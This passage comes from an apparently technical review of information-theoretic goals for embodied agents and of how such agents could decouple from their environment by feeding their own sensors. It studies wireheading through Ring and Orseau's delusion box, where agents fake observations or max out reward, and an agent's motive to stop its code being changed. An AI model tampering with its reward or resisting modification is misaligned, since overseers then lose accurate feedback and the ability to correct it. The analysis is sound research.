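For the camera robot, the colour now in front of the camera determines the next reading, so I(S′;E) is 2 bits. The current reading already shows that colour, so I(S′;E|S) is zero and NTIC is 2 bits. For the counter robot, both terms are zero as long as the counter and the disc started at unrelated moments, so NTIC is zero.

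Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, which Ay co-wrote, put the same quantity in a form that shows its relation to PI:

NTIC = I(S′;S) − I(S′;S|E).

I(S′;S) is one-step PI, and I(S′;S|E) is the PI that remains once the state of the environment is known. The remaining PI is zero for the camera robot and 2 bits, its full PI, for the counter robot. In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger and colleagues proposed the remaining PI, conditioned on the environment's whole history, as a first measure of a system's autonomy. By this measure, the counter robot is as autonomous as a robot with a four-valued sensor can be.

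A system is informationally closed if I(S′;E|S) is zero, which means that knowing the environment's state doesn't improve a prediction of the system's next state from its current one. The closure is trivial if I(S′;E) is also zero, because the system's next state is then independent of the environment. Trivial closure is the closest formal counterpart of what Ay called dreaming, but it isn't sufficient, since a broken sensor that always reads 0 is also trivially closed. A dreaming agent must also have high predictive information.

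The robot in the coloured room shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Let E be the wall in front of the robot, and suppose the robot chooses at random between turning and writing, as before.

| Share of write commands | One-step PI | NTIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 25% | 1.60 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 50% | 1.71 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 75% | 1.84 bits | 0.07 bits |
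| 100% | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |

NTIC falls much faster than PI rises. Each write command advances the reading while the robot keeps facing the same wall, so after a few in a row the reading no longer matches the wall. An observer who tracked NTIC would notice the decoupling early, when PI had hardly changed.

### Cases that NTIC alone misjudges

An NTIC of zero doesn't always mean that an agent has decoupled. Suppose the disc jumps to a random colour at every step, and the camera shows each colour one step late. Every reading then comes from the disc, but NTIC is zero because its two terms cancel. NTIC can also be negative, for example if a robot gets its next reading by adding the number of the disc's random colour to its current reading, starting again at 1 after 4. Neither number predicts the next reading by itself, but together they determine it.

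| Robot | PI | I(S′;E) | I(S′;E\|S) | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on its own counter | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Films a turning disc | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Films a disc that jumps at random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Adds the random colour to its reading | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

An observer therefore has to report both terms, not just their difference. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) also points out that a high NTIC doesn't guarantee that little information is flowing in.

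In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) study a system that observes a series of independent random events and counts the outcomes, which is all a Bayesian learner needs to estimate the probabilities. Their version of NTIC covers all past observations and equals the entropy of the count minus the entropy of a single observation. For a fair coin, this is about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses and 6.7 bits after 10,000, and it grows without limit. Yet the system never becomes informationally closed, because each toss still gives it 1 bit of new information.

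The coin example also shows that the information in NTIC may be about the past, since the count contains a lot of information about earlier tosses but none about how a fair coin will land next. Similarly, a robot that replayed yesterday's camera pictures could have an NTIC of zero with respect to the room's current state, but a positive NTIC if E included a long enough history of the room. Whether that robot counts as dreaming depends on whether the observer cares about the room's current state or its history.

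NTIC can also be high because the agent influences the environment, even if the environment doesn't influence the agent. Krakauer and colleagues note that closure does not require causal independence, only that the system can predict whatever influence the environment has. In the earlier example of an open-loop controller, a timer runs a washing machine. If the timer steps through four stages and each stage puts the drum into a matching condition, the timer has an NTIC of 2 bits with respect to the drum, even though nothing in the drum affects the timer. An agent could likewise generate its own sensor readings and send its motors commands that make the world match them.

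Even when the environment does affect a system, the value doesn't show how. Chang and colleagues distinguish modelling, where the system's own dynamics stay synchronised with the environment, from passive adaptation, where the system just copies its sensors. The camera robot copies, while a robot with an internal counter that the camera occasionally corrected would be modelling, yet both would score 2 bits. Chang and colleagues argue that modelling can achieve higher NTIC than copying if the environment is more predictable than the observations of it.

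A robot that models the disc and one that has decoupled from it can both use a counter. They differ in whether anything would correct the counter if it were wrong, and a single recording may not show this. In one long run, a free-running counter stays the same number of steps ahead of the disc, so an observer who estimated NTIC from that run would get 2 bits even for a robot with no camera. To get the correct value of zero, the observer has to pool runs with different starting points or make the disc turn irregularly.

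Reports that learning produces closure need the same care. *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2023) presents experiments in which simulated spiking neural networks that avoid stimuli become informationally closed. This closure could take either form, since a network may have learned to predict a stimulus or may have stopped receiving it.

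### Transfer entropy

I(S′;E|S) is the one-step form of transfer entropy, which researchers have often used to measure how strongly one process affects another. The full version, from a process Y to a process X, is

T(Y → X) = I(X_t ; past of Y | past of X).

Transfer entropy from Y to X measures how much Y's past improves a prediction of X that already uses X's own past. Ay and Zahedi show that the transfer entropy from the environment to the sensors is not a reliable test for decoupling, because it can be zero when the agent is still coupled to its environment and above zero when it has decoupled.

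Transfer entropy can vanish between processes that are tightly coupled. In one example, X and Y each take the value +1 or −1. At every step, each independently takes the opposite of Y's previous value with probability b, regardless of X's previous value. Both processes are coin tosses at b = 0.5, and Y completely determines X at b = 1, so the influence of Y on X should grow steadily as b rises from 0.5 to 1.

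| Probability b | Information flow from Y to X | Transfer entropy from Y to X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.92 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The middle column is Ay and Zahedi's alternative, explained below, and it behaves as expected. Transfer entropy rises to about a third of a bit and then falls back to zero. As b approaches 1, X and Y nearly always have the same value, because both have just reacted to the same thing. X's past then provides almost all the information that Y's past would, so Y adds little to the prediction even though all the causal influence comes from Y. The difference between the two columns is exactly X's one-step PI.

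The robot that films the turning disc is in the same position as X at b = 1. Its transfer entropy from the environment is zero, like the counter robot's, so anyone relying on this test would conclude that the camera robot had decoupled too. The robot in the coloured room also has a one-step transfer entropy of zero, whatever the share of write commands, because a knock changes the wall and the reading at the same moment.

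The opposite error is also possible, because transfer entropy can be positive without any causal influence. Ay and Zahedi show that this can happen under open-loop control, where the world has no effect on the agent's actions, because the world and the controller share a history. Suppose the owner of the washing machine chooses the wool programme for wool and the cotton programme for cotton, equally often, and both programmes begin by filling the drum. Once the drum is full, the past commands don't show which programme is running, but the laundry does. The transfer entropy from the world to the next command is therefore 1 bit, even though swapping the laundry wouldn't change what the timer did.

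The same thing can happen to a passive observer. If a security camera's memory holds footage from before the experimenter began recording, the memory can help predict the next picture without affecting it.

### Changing the world by hand

Swapping the laundry is an intervention, the operation that do(a) stood for earlier: the experimenter sets one variable by force and leaves the rest of the system to respond as it normally would. Ay and Zahedi's information flow is mutual information calculated from such interventions:

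IF(Y → X) = Σ p(y) Σ p(x|do(y)) log₂ [p(x|do(y)) / Σ p(y*) p(x|do(y*))],

where y* runs over all the values of Y. In practice, an experimenter would set Y to each of its values as often as that value normally occurs, and then work out how much the chosen value revealed about X. In the example with two processes, this gives the middle column of the table.

Interventions resolve the difficult cases above. If someone turns the disc to a random colour, the camera robot's next reading depends on that colour, and the information flow from disc to sensor is 2 bits. The counter robot keeps counting, so its information flow is zero even if the counter and the disc had been in step. Refilling or emptying the drum does not affect the washing machine's timer. In the coloured room, moving the robot to face a different wall changes a turning robot's next reading but does not affect a writing robot's cycle.

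Interventions are also the only way to test an agent whose environment stays the same. If the walls of a corridor never move, E has a single value and an entropy of zero, so its mutual information with any other variable is also zero. Even a robot that steered perfectly by those walls would have an NTIC of zero with respect to them. To test whether the robot responds to the walls, an experimenter would have to move one or run the robot in many different corridors.

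Forcing a variable may, however, disturb the system. Ay and Zahedi point out that this could change the pattern of information flow itself, so the measurement may not describe how the agent normally works. For example, a robot that someone keeps picking up and turning round might learn to rely on its sensors more, or less, than before.

The experimenter must also decide what to include in E. The robot that waves its arm in empty air has high NTIC if E includes the arm and almost none if E covers only the room. Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding an individual's boundary by adding variables to a system until the system stops getting better at predicting itself. That could settle whether the arm belongs to the robot, but to measure whether the robot has decoupled from the room, the experimenter must still leave the arm out of E.

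### What the agent can work out for itself

All of these tests require access to the environment's state, which an agent doesn't have. From its own records it can calculate its PI and the effect of its commands on its readings, using the formula given earlier. Ay and Zahedi add a formula for the effect of the controller's state c on the next reading s:

p(s|do(c)) = Σ p(a|c) Σ p(s|c*,a) p(c*),

where the sums run over the commands a and all the controller states c*. Putting these probabilities into the definition of information flow gives IF(C → S) without anyone having to intervene. Ay and Zahedi call this virtual intervention, and they leave open whether it avoids the problem of disturbing the system.

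An agent can't use this formula to find out that it has decoupled because, like the earlier formula for commands, it doesn't separate effects through the world from effects along a wire. A robot that only ever writes also stops producing the data it would need for a comparison.

The formula for IF(C → S) gives a wrong answer when the controller has a direct link to the sensor, because it assumes that the controller can affect the readings only through its commands. Suppose a robot's controller writes a cycle straight into the sensor while the motors stand still. There is only one command, so the formula reduces to p(s|do(c)) = p(s) and the calculated information flow is zero, even though the controller produces all the readings.

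Sensors can't stand in for the environment either, at least not in an agent with an internal link. Albantakis uses them this way in her software for analysing small evolved agents, which is reasonable because only the environment sets those agents' sensors. But if a robot can write to its own sensor, this method treats what the robot writes as the environment. If the robot wrote a perfect four-step cycle, its controller would have an NTIC of 2 bits, the same as if it were following the disc.

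### Measures of morphological computation

Zahedi and Ay's *Quantifying Morphological Computation* deals with another part of the loop, the step from one state of the world to the next. Their measures rest on two ideas about how to credit the body and surroundings with a share of an agent's behaviour. In their simplest form, the corresponding quantities are

I(W′;W|A) and I(W′;A|W).

I(W′;W|A) measures how much the world's current state contributes to its next state once the action is known. A heavy flywheel has a high value because its next position depends mostly on where it is now and little on a brief command to the motor. I(W′;A|W) measures how much the action contributes once the state of the world is known, so here a low value indicates a lot of morphological computation. The lone wheeled robot has a low value because its weight made three different commands lead to the same next speed.

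Neither quantity is a test for decoupling. When the robot in the coloured room does nothing but write, it keeps facing the same wall whatever it commands. Over many runs with different starting positions, I(W′;W|A) is 2 bits and I(W′;A|W) is zero, so the robot gets the highest possible score for morphological computation. The world completely determines its own next state, but only because the robot no longer affects it. Both formulas also leave out the sensor, so they can't be used to tell whether the robot's readings are related to the wall.

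### Busy controllers on a racetrack

Another way to look for decoupling would be to examine the controller. If an agent generates its experience internally, one might expect its controller to be very active and the agent to rely little on its body. Carlotta Langer and Ay have measured both in simulation.

In *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, simulated two-wheeled robots had to survive on a racetrack, where they died if their bodies touched a wall. Each wheel could turn only fast or slowly, so the robots could go straight at two speeds or turn by about 10 degrees, but never stop. Two feelers detected contact with a wall but not its distance. Langer and Ay varied the feelers' length from 0.5 to 2.75 units, while the robots' top speed was 0.6 units per step. Longer feelers give an earlier warning, which lets the body contribute more to avoiding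 walls.

For each feeler length, Langer and Ay recorded 20 million sensor and motor values from robots moving at random and used them to estimate the probability of each next reading. They then found policies with a method called planning as inference, instead of having the robots learn by trial and error. The method treats the actions as unknowns and adjusts the policy to make survival as likely as possible. It can stop at a local optimum, which gave them a range of strategies to compare.

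Langer and Ay measured the strength of a connection as the distance between the robot's actual probability distribution and the closest distribution that lacks that connection. For the connections between controller nodes, this distance is a version of integrated information. Integrated information comes from a theory of consciousness, but they use it only to measure how complex the processing is.

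The more a robot could rely on its body's interaction with the track, which is a form of morphological computation, the less information its controller integrated. The same relationship appeared in a group of robots whose controllers had no influence on their actions. Integrated information can therefore be high or low in a controller that has no effect on behaviour, and Langer and Ay conclude that one must also measure the information flowing into and out of the controller.

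This opposition raises the question of why a robot with a well-designed body would need a complex controller at all. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) studied learning as a possible answer. They put similar robots on a racetrack, where a robot that touched a wall now got stuck until it turned away. Some robots could use the recorded probabilities directly, which gave them in effect a perfect model of the world. Others had to learn an internal world model that predicted the next sensor reading from the controller's state and the last command. Their training alternated between improving the behaviour and fitting the internal model to what the robot had experienced.

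Robots with a perfect model needed almost no involvement from the controller. When Langer and Ay made that model less accurate, the controller influenced behaviour more and morphological computation fell. Integrated information started high in the robots that had to learn a model, then declined in the successful ones as they learned. It stayed high in the less successful ones, which made less use of their bodies.

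Langer and Ay also tested robots whose two controller nodes couldn't exchange information. Most of these robots barely learned the task. The few that succeeded combined their sources of information in the prediction mechanism instead, so the complexity had moved to another part of the robot.

A busy controller in these experiments was therefore usually a sign that the robot was still learning about its surroundings. It still depended on its feelers because it was using their readings to correct its model, even though its high integration and low morphological computation might look like withdrawal from the world.

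A dreaming agent may have a very simple controller. The robot that writes 1, 2, 3, 4 into its own sensor needs only a table with four entries, one for each reading. It processes a single variable, so it has nothing to integrate, and by these measures it would look much like a robot that had mastered the racetrack.

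## Other objectives that reward turning away from the world

Researchers have defined several goals besides PI that depend only on an agent's own signals. In 2016 the mathematician Jürgen Jost compared some of them by looking for the easiest way to satisfy each. An agent that minimises sensory surprise can close its eyes, and one that maximises novelty can watch random noise. For an agent that maximises empowerment, which measures its control over its own sensors, he suggested "Wiggle your feet and look at them".

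Jost found both empowerment and predictive information still "somewhat solipsistic", and then considered information closure and his own proposal based on learning. He called his examples caricatures and said that the published versions, which look several steps ahead, are stronger.

The three caricatures need only eyelids, a source of noise and a pair of feet, respectively, not an internal link. Maximising PI already rules out the first two, because a constant stream and white noise both have zero PI.

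### Surprise and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. Surprise is −log p, as in the definition of entropy, where p is the probability of a sensory reading under the organism's model of the world. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. An organism can lower its free energy by changing its predictions or by acting to change what it senses. Critics object that the surest way to avoid surprise would then be to find a dark room and stay there, which most animals don't do.

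*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) presents the dispute as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton puts the objection as a dilemma. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, an agent's best policy is to block out the data or move to the least stimulating place it can reach. If an agent can interpret its data in any way at all, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the claim that agents reduce surprise becomes true by definition.

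Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. The dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the readings, whereas organisms minimise H(s|m), their average surprise under a model m that evolution and experience have shaped. (This isn't the conditional entropy defined earlier, because m is one fixed model and not a random variable.)

Suppose an eye can register "dark" or one of three colours. A surface animal's model gives "dark" a probability of 0.01 and each colour 0.33. A cave animal's model gives "dark" 0.97 and each colour 0.01.

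| Place | Entropy of the readings | Average surprise, surface animal | Average surprise, cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Lit room, three colours equally often | 1.58 bits | 1.60 bits | 6.64 bits |

A surface animal should leave the dark room, but a cave animal should stay. Friston, Thornton and Clark point out that animals adapted to caves exist.

This answers the objection about dark rooms, but it wouldn't stop an agent with an internal link from decoupling. Suppose a model gives daylight a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. In a world that matches the model, the average surprise is 0.47 bits. An agent that could write to its own eye could reduce this to 0.15 bits by writing "daylight" every time. The same holds for any fixed model of single readings, because the average surprise of a varied stream can't be lower than the surprise of its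 least surprising value. If the model also predicted how readings follow each other, the agent could write the most likely sequence.

Friston's account explains why animals don't end up like this. The readings that count include the body's own condition, so an animal that showed its eyes a picture of food would still sense its hunger, unless the link reached those sensors too. In that case the animal would starve, and natural selection would remove it, whatever its surprise had been. The designer of an artificial agent would have to supply some other check.

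The three disagree about how much this appeal to selection explains. Thornton imagines robots that film football matches. They all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing, because it finds images made of blobs unsurprising. Another considers plain pink improbable and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark replies that selection would limit which of these robots survived, but he doubts Friston's further claim that every environment has a single best model, because many species are adapted to the same wood. Friston accepts that minimising surprise is a truism and argues that free energy explains how organisms achieve it.

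Later writers have split the dark-room problem into parts. *The Problems with Prediction* divides it into three concerns: whether the theory has empirical content, whether it can specify which surroundings an organism will seek, and whether it can account for exploration. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes the dark-room problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", and separates it from the question of why agents actively look for new states. An animal whose model predicts a lit room has a reason to leave a dark one, but not necessarily a reason to explore further.

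A newer version of the theory gives agents prior preferences and has them minimise the free energy they expect in future. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, this solves the dark-room problem because humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. Another response is that agents leave the room because they optimistically expect to find something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought out the dark would also be acting on its expectations, so optimism can't explain the difference between the two agents. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) discuss the same problem in *Curious inferences*, a reply to Sun and Firestone.

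The robots that maximise PI are closer to Thornton's first case. They too use the frequencies of their own readings, and only the H(S′) term of PI keeps them out of the dark room.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a goal based on control instead of prediction. Like Ay's group, they wanted a measure that would apply to any body and any environment. They defined what an agent does entirely by the results it can perceive.

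Their measure treats the route from actuators to sensors as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions and receives it as a sensor reading n steps later. The capacity of the channel is the most information that the reading can carry about the actions, under the best possible way of choosing them:

empowerment = max I(A_t, …, A_t+n−1 ; S_t+n),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the action sequence. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the sensor can distinguish. It is zero if nothing the agent does affects its sensor.

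Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whereas predictive information depends on what it does. An agent can sit still and have high empowerment, as long as its actions would have effects it could perceive. To raise its empowerment, it has to move to a place where its actions have more distinguishable results, or acquire better sensors and actuators.

Klyubin and colleagues tested the second option by evolving sensors for a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. The agent could stay still or step to one of four neighbouring cells. A sensor consisted of up to 20 sampling points around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal. Ten cells from the source, the best sensor gave a four-step empowerment of 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 points. Twenty cells away along both axes, the best sensor reached only 2.81 bits, because four steps there barely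 changed the direction of the source. Empowerment therefore depended on where the agent was in the world, which is some evidence against calling it solipsistic.

A numerical example illustrates Jost's point about looking several steps ahead. Suppose an agent on an open grid can have either a sensor that detects which of eight positions its foot is in or one that detects which cell it stands in. If every movement succeeds, the foot sensor gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits regardless of how many steps the measure covers.

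| Steps ahead | Cells within reach | Empowerment, cell sensor | Empowerment, foot sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 41 | 5.36 bits | 3 bits |

One step ahead, the agent does better by watching its foot. From two steps on, it does better by finding out where it is.

An internal link removes this advantage. Klyubin and colleagues don't consider such a link, because in their causal graph only the body and environment affect the sensor. Their closest example is an animal that lives in complete darkness. Empowerment would favour losing its eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, empowerment would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. The flash passes through the world, but it has the same effect as a command that writes to the sensor.

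The robot in the coloured room shows what a true internal link would do. Over one step, its empowerment is as follows:

| Surroundings | Turn commands only | Turn and write commands |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours, robot knocked one time in ten | 1.50 bits | 2 bits |
| Four colours, robot never knocked | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two walls the same colour, robot never knocked | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Dark room, sensor always reads 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

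Without the link, a robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to leave the dark room for one where its actions make a difference. The link raises its empowerment to 2 bits everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any room. The link has this effect even if the robot never uses it, whereas a robot that maximises PI has to keep writing to get its score.

Looking further ahead helped with full PI because the controller's memory limited what it could generate alone. Empowerment has no such limit, because Klyubin and colleagues give their agent "free will", meaning that they choose the action sequence without regard to the system's state or to whether the controller could have produced that sequence. If the measure covered all the readings over ten steps instead of just the last one, a robot with write commands would have 20 bits of empowerment. That is the maximum for ten readings of a four-valued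 sensor, so the world couldn't add anything.

Klyubin and colleagues also propose that maximising empowerment would push evolution to exploit all existing and "newly appearing" communication channels. By their definition, a reliable internal link is such a channel. A link less reliable than turning might have no effect. For example, with the faulty write commands considered earlier, the robot that gets knocked would stay at 1.50 bits.

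### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. Their agents are idealised planners based on AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent gives a prior probability to every computer program that could be its environment, discards the programs that contradict its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under those that remain.

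Between the agent and the rest of the environment, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box". At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box to run. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent can change this at any time, for example by making the box output 1 regardless of oᵉ. The inner environment has no access to the program. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists, so they don't address how it would discover the box.

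The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 each time it predicts its next observation correctly and 0 otherwise. Their argument that it will use the box has three steps:

1. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments, by probability. An agent therefore makes about −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on an environment with prior probability ρ.
2. The set of all environments that contain a delusion box is more probable than the one true environment, which is a member of that set. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn exactly how its world works. If the priors were 2⁻⁵⁰ for the set and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the true environment, it would need about 50 errors instead of 1,000.
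3. Once the agent believes in the box, it can program a predictable sequence and make no more errors. Observations from the inner environment could only add errors, so it blocks them out.

Ring and Orseau call this an argument rather than a proof. The third step depends on the world being hard to predict. An agent that already predicted its world perfectly would gain nothing from the box, just as the robot in the coloured room gains no PI by writing if nothing ever knocks it.

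The result is close to Ay's dreaming, except that a prediction-seeker scores just as well with an endless row of 1s as with a varied sequence, whereas a PI-maximiser needs variety. A prediction-seeker may not even need the box, because its predictions will also be correct in a dark room if it can find one.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about two other agents. A reinforcement-learning agent, which receives its reward as part of each observation, can set the reward to its maximum. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box existing passes 1/(2 − r̄). That is 67% for an r̄ of 0.5, and 91% for an r̄ of 0.9. A goal-seeking agent can fake the observations that would count as success. However, the reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify its reward and can leave the rest of the observation alone,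 whereas the prediction-seeker has to replace everything it can't predict. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward no longer reflects how well it is doing, but it can still see the world, so it hasn't decoupled in the sense used here.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility is higher the more environments it can rule out by some distant time, so it looks for observations that it can't predict. The delusion box is little use for this, because when the agent programs it with a fixed sequence, every environment with a box would return that same sequence and the agent can't tell them apart. To find out which one it is in, it has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, and suggest that this kind of agent may suit artificial general intelligence best. Their argument covers a version that already knows the true environment,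 but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

An agent of this kind could still fit Jost's second caricature. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so a long series of coin tosses in one of them is part of a very complicated program. Each toss halves the probability of what the agent has seen so far, and the agent counts this drop as knowledge gained. It might therefore spend its time watching noise. It would still be coupled to its environment, but to a part from which it could learn nothing useful.

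Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In their simplified case, the environment can turn the prediction-seeker into a "simpleton" that passes observations straight through the box. After the change, it would make many prediction errors for a long time, so the prediction-seeker has a reason to protect itself. It must look at the world to detect danger, but looking causes prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may still find the box appealing.

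A robot that maximised PI over a long period might similarly have to look for a charger now and then, because its sensor stream would stop if its battery ran out. The learning rule of Zahedi and colleagues wouldn't lead it to a charger to keep the stream going, because the rule scores each command only by the next sensor reading.

Ring and Orseau's argument holds even though they count the delusion box as part of the environment. The remedy Ay described likewise assigns everything physical to the world. If a robot can put a screen in front of its camera and project pictures onto it, every arrow in the causal graph runs through the world, as that remedy requires, but the robot still controls what it sees.

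*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility on the agent's model of its environment instead of on its observations. An agent then gains no utility from an observation it knows is fake. The proposal needs an accurate model, but the paper argues that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures anyway, such as an agent mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

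### How predictive information compares

| What the agent maximises | Degenerate optimum | Does this need an internal link? | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low surprise, from raw frequencies | Constant readings, as in a dark room | No | A model that expects varied readings |
| Low surprise, under a fixed model | The readings that the model rates most likely, over and over | Only if the world doesn't supply them | Selection by survival, or sensors that the link can't reach |
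| Novelty | Random noise | No | Rewarding learning instead |
| Empowerment | Control over its own limbs, or over the sensor itself | Not for limbs | Looking further ahead, if there is no link |
| Correct predictions | Any stream that it can predict perfectly | No, if it can find a dark room | Danger to the agent |
| One-step PI | A varied cycle that it generates itself | Not if its own body can produce the cycle | A world more predictable than the link |

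PI is harder to satisfy trivially than most of these goals, because the readings must be both varied and regular. If an agent's body can't supply such readings and its surroundings are too irregular, an internal link is the obvious remaining source. This may be why Ay warned about internal links rather than the kind of room described in the dark-room objection.

The last column lists different kinds of obstacles to turning away from the world. Looking further ahead changes the agent's goal, but danger and selection work only if the world can harm the agent. In a safe laboratory, neither danger nor selection would push a PI-maximising robot to stay in contact with its surroundings.

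### Prediction and usable energy

A goal measured in energy might seem harder to satisfy by turning away from the world, since imagined food provides no energy. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) calculate how much work an agent can extract from its exchanges with an environment. They find that agents which predict as well as possible are generally inefficient at extracting work when their actions influence what they sense next.

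In their model, the agent receives each percept on a physical carrier, such as a particle that can sit in one of two places, and returns the carrier with its next action. If the agent knows where the particle is, it can gain work by letting the position become random. The average work per step is at most

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

where M is the agent's memory just before the percept S arrives, and A is the action it has just taken. The unit is the least energy that erasing one bit requires. The agent gains most if it can predict its percepts but its memory contains nothing about its actions.

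These two aims are compatible when actions don't affect percepts. Fiderer and colleagues prove that an efficient agent in such an environment must predict as well as its memory allows and choose its actions completely at random, without remembering them. When actions do affect percepts, remembering an action helps the agent predict the next percept but reduces the first term.

The proof uses a simple environment in which action 0 always leads to percept 0, and action 1 leads to percept 0 or 1 with equal probability.

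| Agent | H(A\|M) | H(S\|M) | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71 and forgets its choice | 0.87 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.27 |
| Chooses 0 and 1 equally often and forgets its choice | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 |
| Remembers its choice in order to predict | 0 bits | 0 bits or more | 0 or less |

The agent in the first row is the best possible for this environment. An agent in the last row predicts as well as possible but can't extract any work on average.

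The theorem proves that such environments exist, but it doesn't imply that prediction is always wasteful. In a second example, Fiderer and colleagues gradually increased the influence of actions on percepts. Predictive agents were efficient when actions had no influence and when actions completely determined each percept they could affect. In between, the best agents the numerical search found remembered some things and forgot others.

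"Predictive" also has a different meaning here. Fiderer and colleagues call an agent maximally predictive if its memory contains everything from the past that would help to predict the next percept. An agent facing white noise meets this condition without remembering anything, because nothing would help. Yet its percepts have no PI. An agent that maximises PI changes its behaviour to make its readings more predictable, and Fiderer and colleagues don't study such agents. Their result is therefore not evidence that PI-maximisers decouple, or that decoupling wastes energy.

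In a simpler and more relevant case from the same paper, each percept is an exact copy of the last action, and the agent can extract no work, whatever its policy. A perfect write command produces such copies, so the robot in the coloured room would score the full 2 bits of PI by writing but gain no energy. It would also gain none by turning in a room where nothing ever knocked it, because each reading would again match the last command. The work calculation, like PI, therefore gives the same result whether an action sets the percept directly or through an environment that always responds as commanded.

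Maximising extracted work wouldn't guarantee contact with a rich environment either. For percepts that actions can't influence, the most work an agent can extract is the logarithm of the number of possible percepts, minus the uncertainty per percept that remains once the past is known. Constant percepts leave no uncertainty, so an agent with a four-valued sensor could extract 2 units per step, the most that any environment allows. If a dark room kept delivering carriers in the same known state, the agent could maximise its extracted work by staying there.

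## Ways to keep the agent coupled to its environment

One remedy is Ay's advice to the robot builder to count everything physical as part of the world. Others change the agent's sensors or its goal. No known study has tested any of these remedies on an agent that could choose between its environment and an internal link, so support for each comes from calculations and from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

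### Counting the body as part of the world

Ay's remedy can't change what an agent does if it only changes how the causal graph is drawn. Suppose the modeller counts the wire that carries the coloured-room robot's written values as part of the world, W. Writing still scores 2 bits and turning 1.50, so the learning rule still favours writing. Even the ceiling from the causal graph holds, because each reading carries 2 bits about W, although both bits are about the wire.

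The remedy works only as a rule for building the robot. If the designer removes the write commands, so that only the camera sets the reading, turning is the best policy left. A designer who checks only the diagram may miss a link still in the machine, such as a program error that overwrites the stored camera picture.

Removing the wire still leaves loops through the body. Suppose the robot has a hand that can hold up one of four coloured cards in front of the camera. If the hand never fails, the robot scores 2 bits by showing itself the cards in order, and its readings carry no information about the room. If the hand fumbles as often as the faulty write commands considered earlier, the robot does better by turning to face the walls. Removing the wire therefore helps to the extent that bodies are less reliable than wires. Bodies often are less reliable, but the lone wheeled robot reached 1.80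 of 2 bits mostly through its own wheels.

Bodies contain even shorter loops than this. *Subjective physics* (2013) treats the inner ear as a sensorimotor system of its own, in which some nerve fibres pick up the vibration of a membrane and others influence that vibration. This loop runs through the world by Ay's definition, although it stays inside the head. The same work treats a single neuron as a perceiver whose world includes all the other neurons.

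What counts as the world thus depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary. In Ay and Löhr's sketch of a model of two interacting agents, each agent's outer world includes the other's sensors, controller and actuators. Suppose a designer splits one robot's controller in two, and one half writes 1, 2, 3, 4 into the other's sensor. For the second half, this stream comes from the world, even though the robot as a whole is still decoupled from its environment.

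### Whether the agent could find its own boundary

A designer might hope that the agent could learn where its body ends and then discount any loop that stays inside it. Ay and Löhr describe exactly what an agent could learn this way. They treat two states of the world as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for all the agent's readings, whatever sequence of commands it sends, so no experiment by the agent could tell them apart. They propose the remaining distinctions as the agent's *Umwelt*. Their other construction, described earlier, can include more distinctions because it uses the world's mechanism α, which the agent doesn't know.

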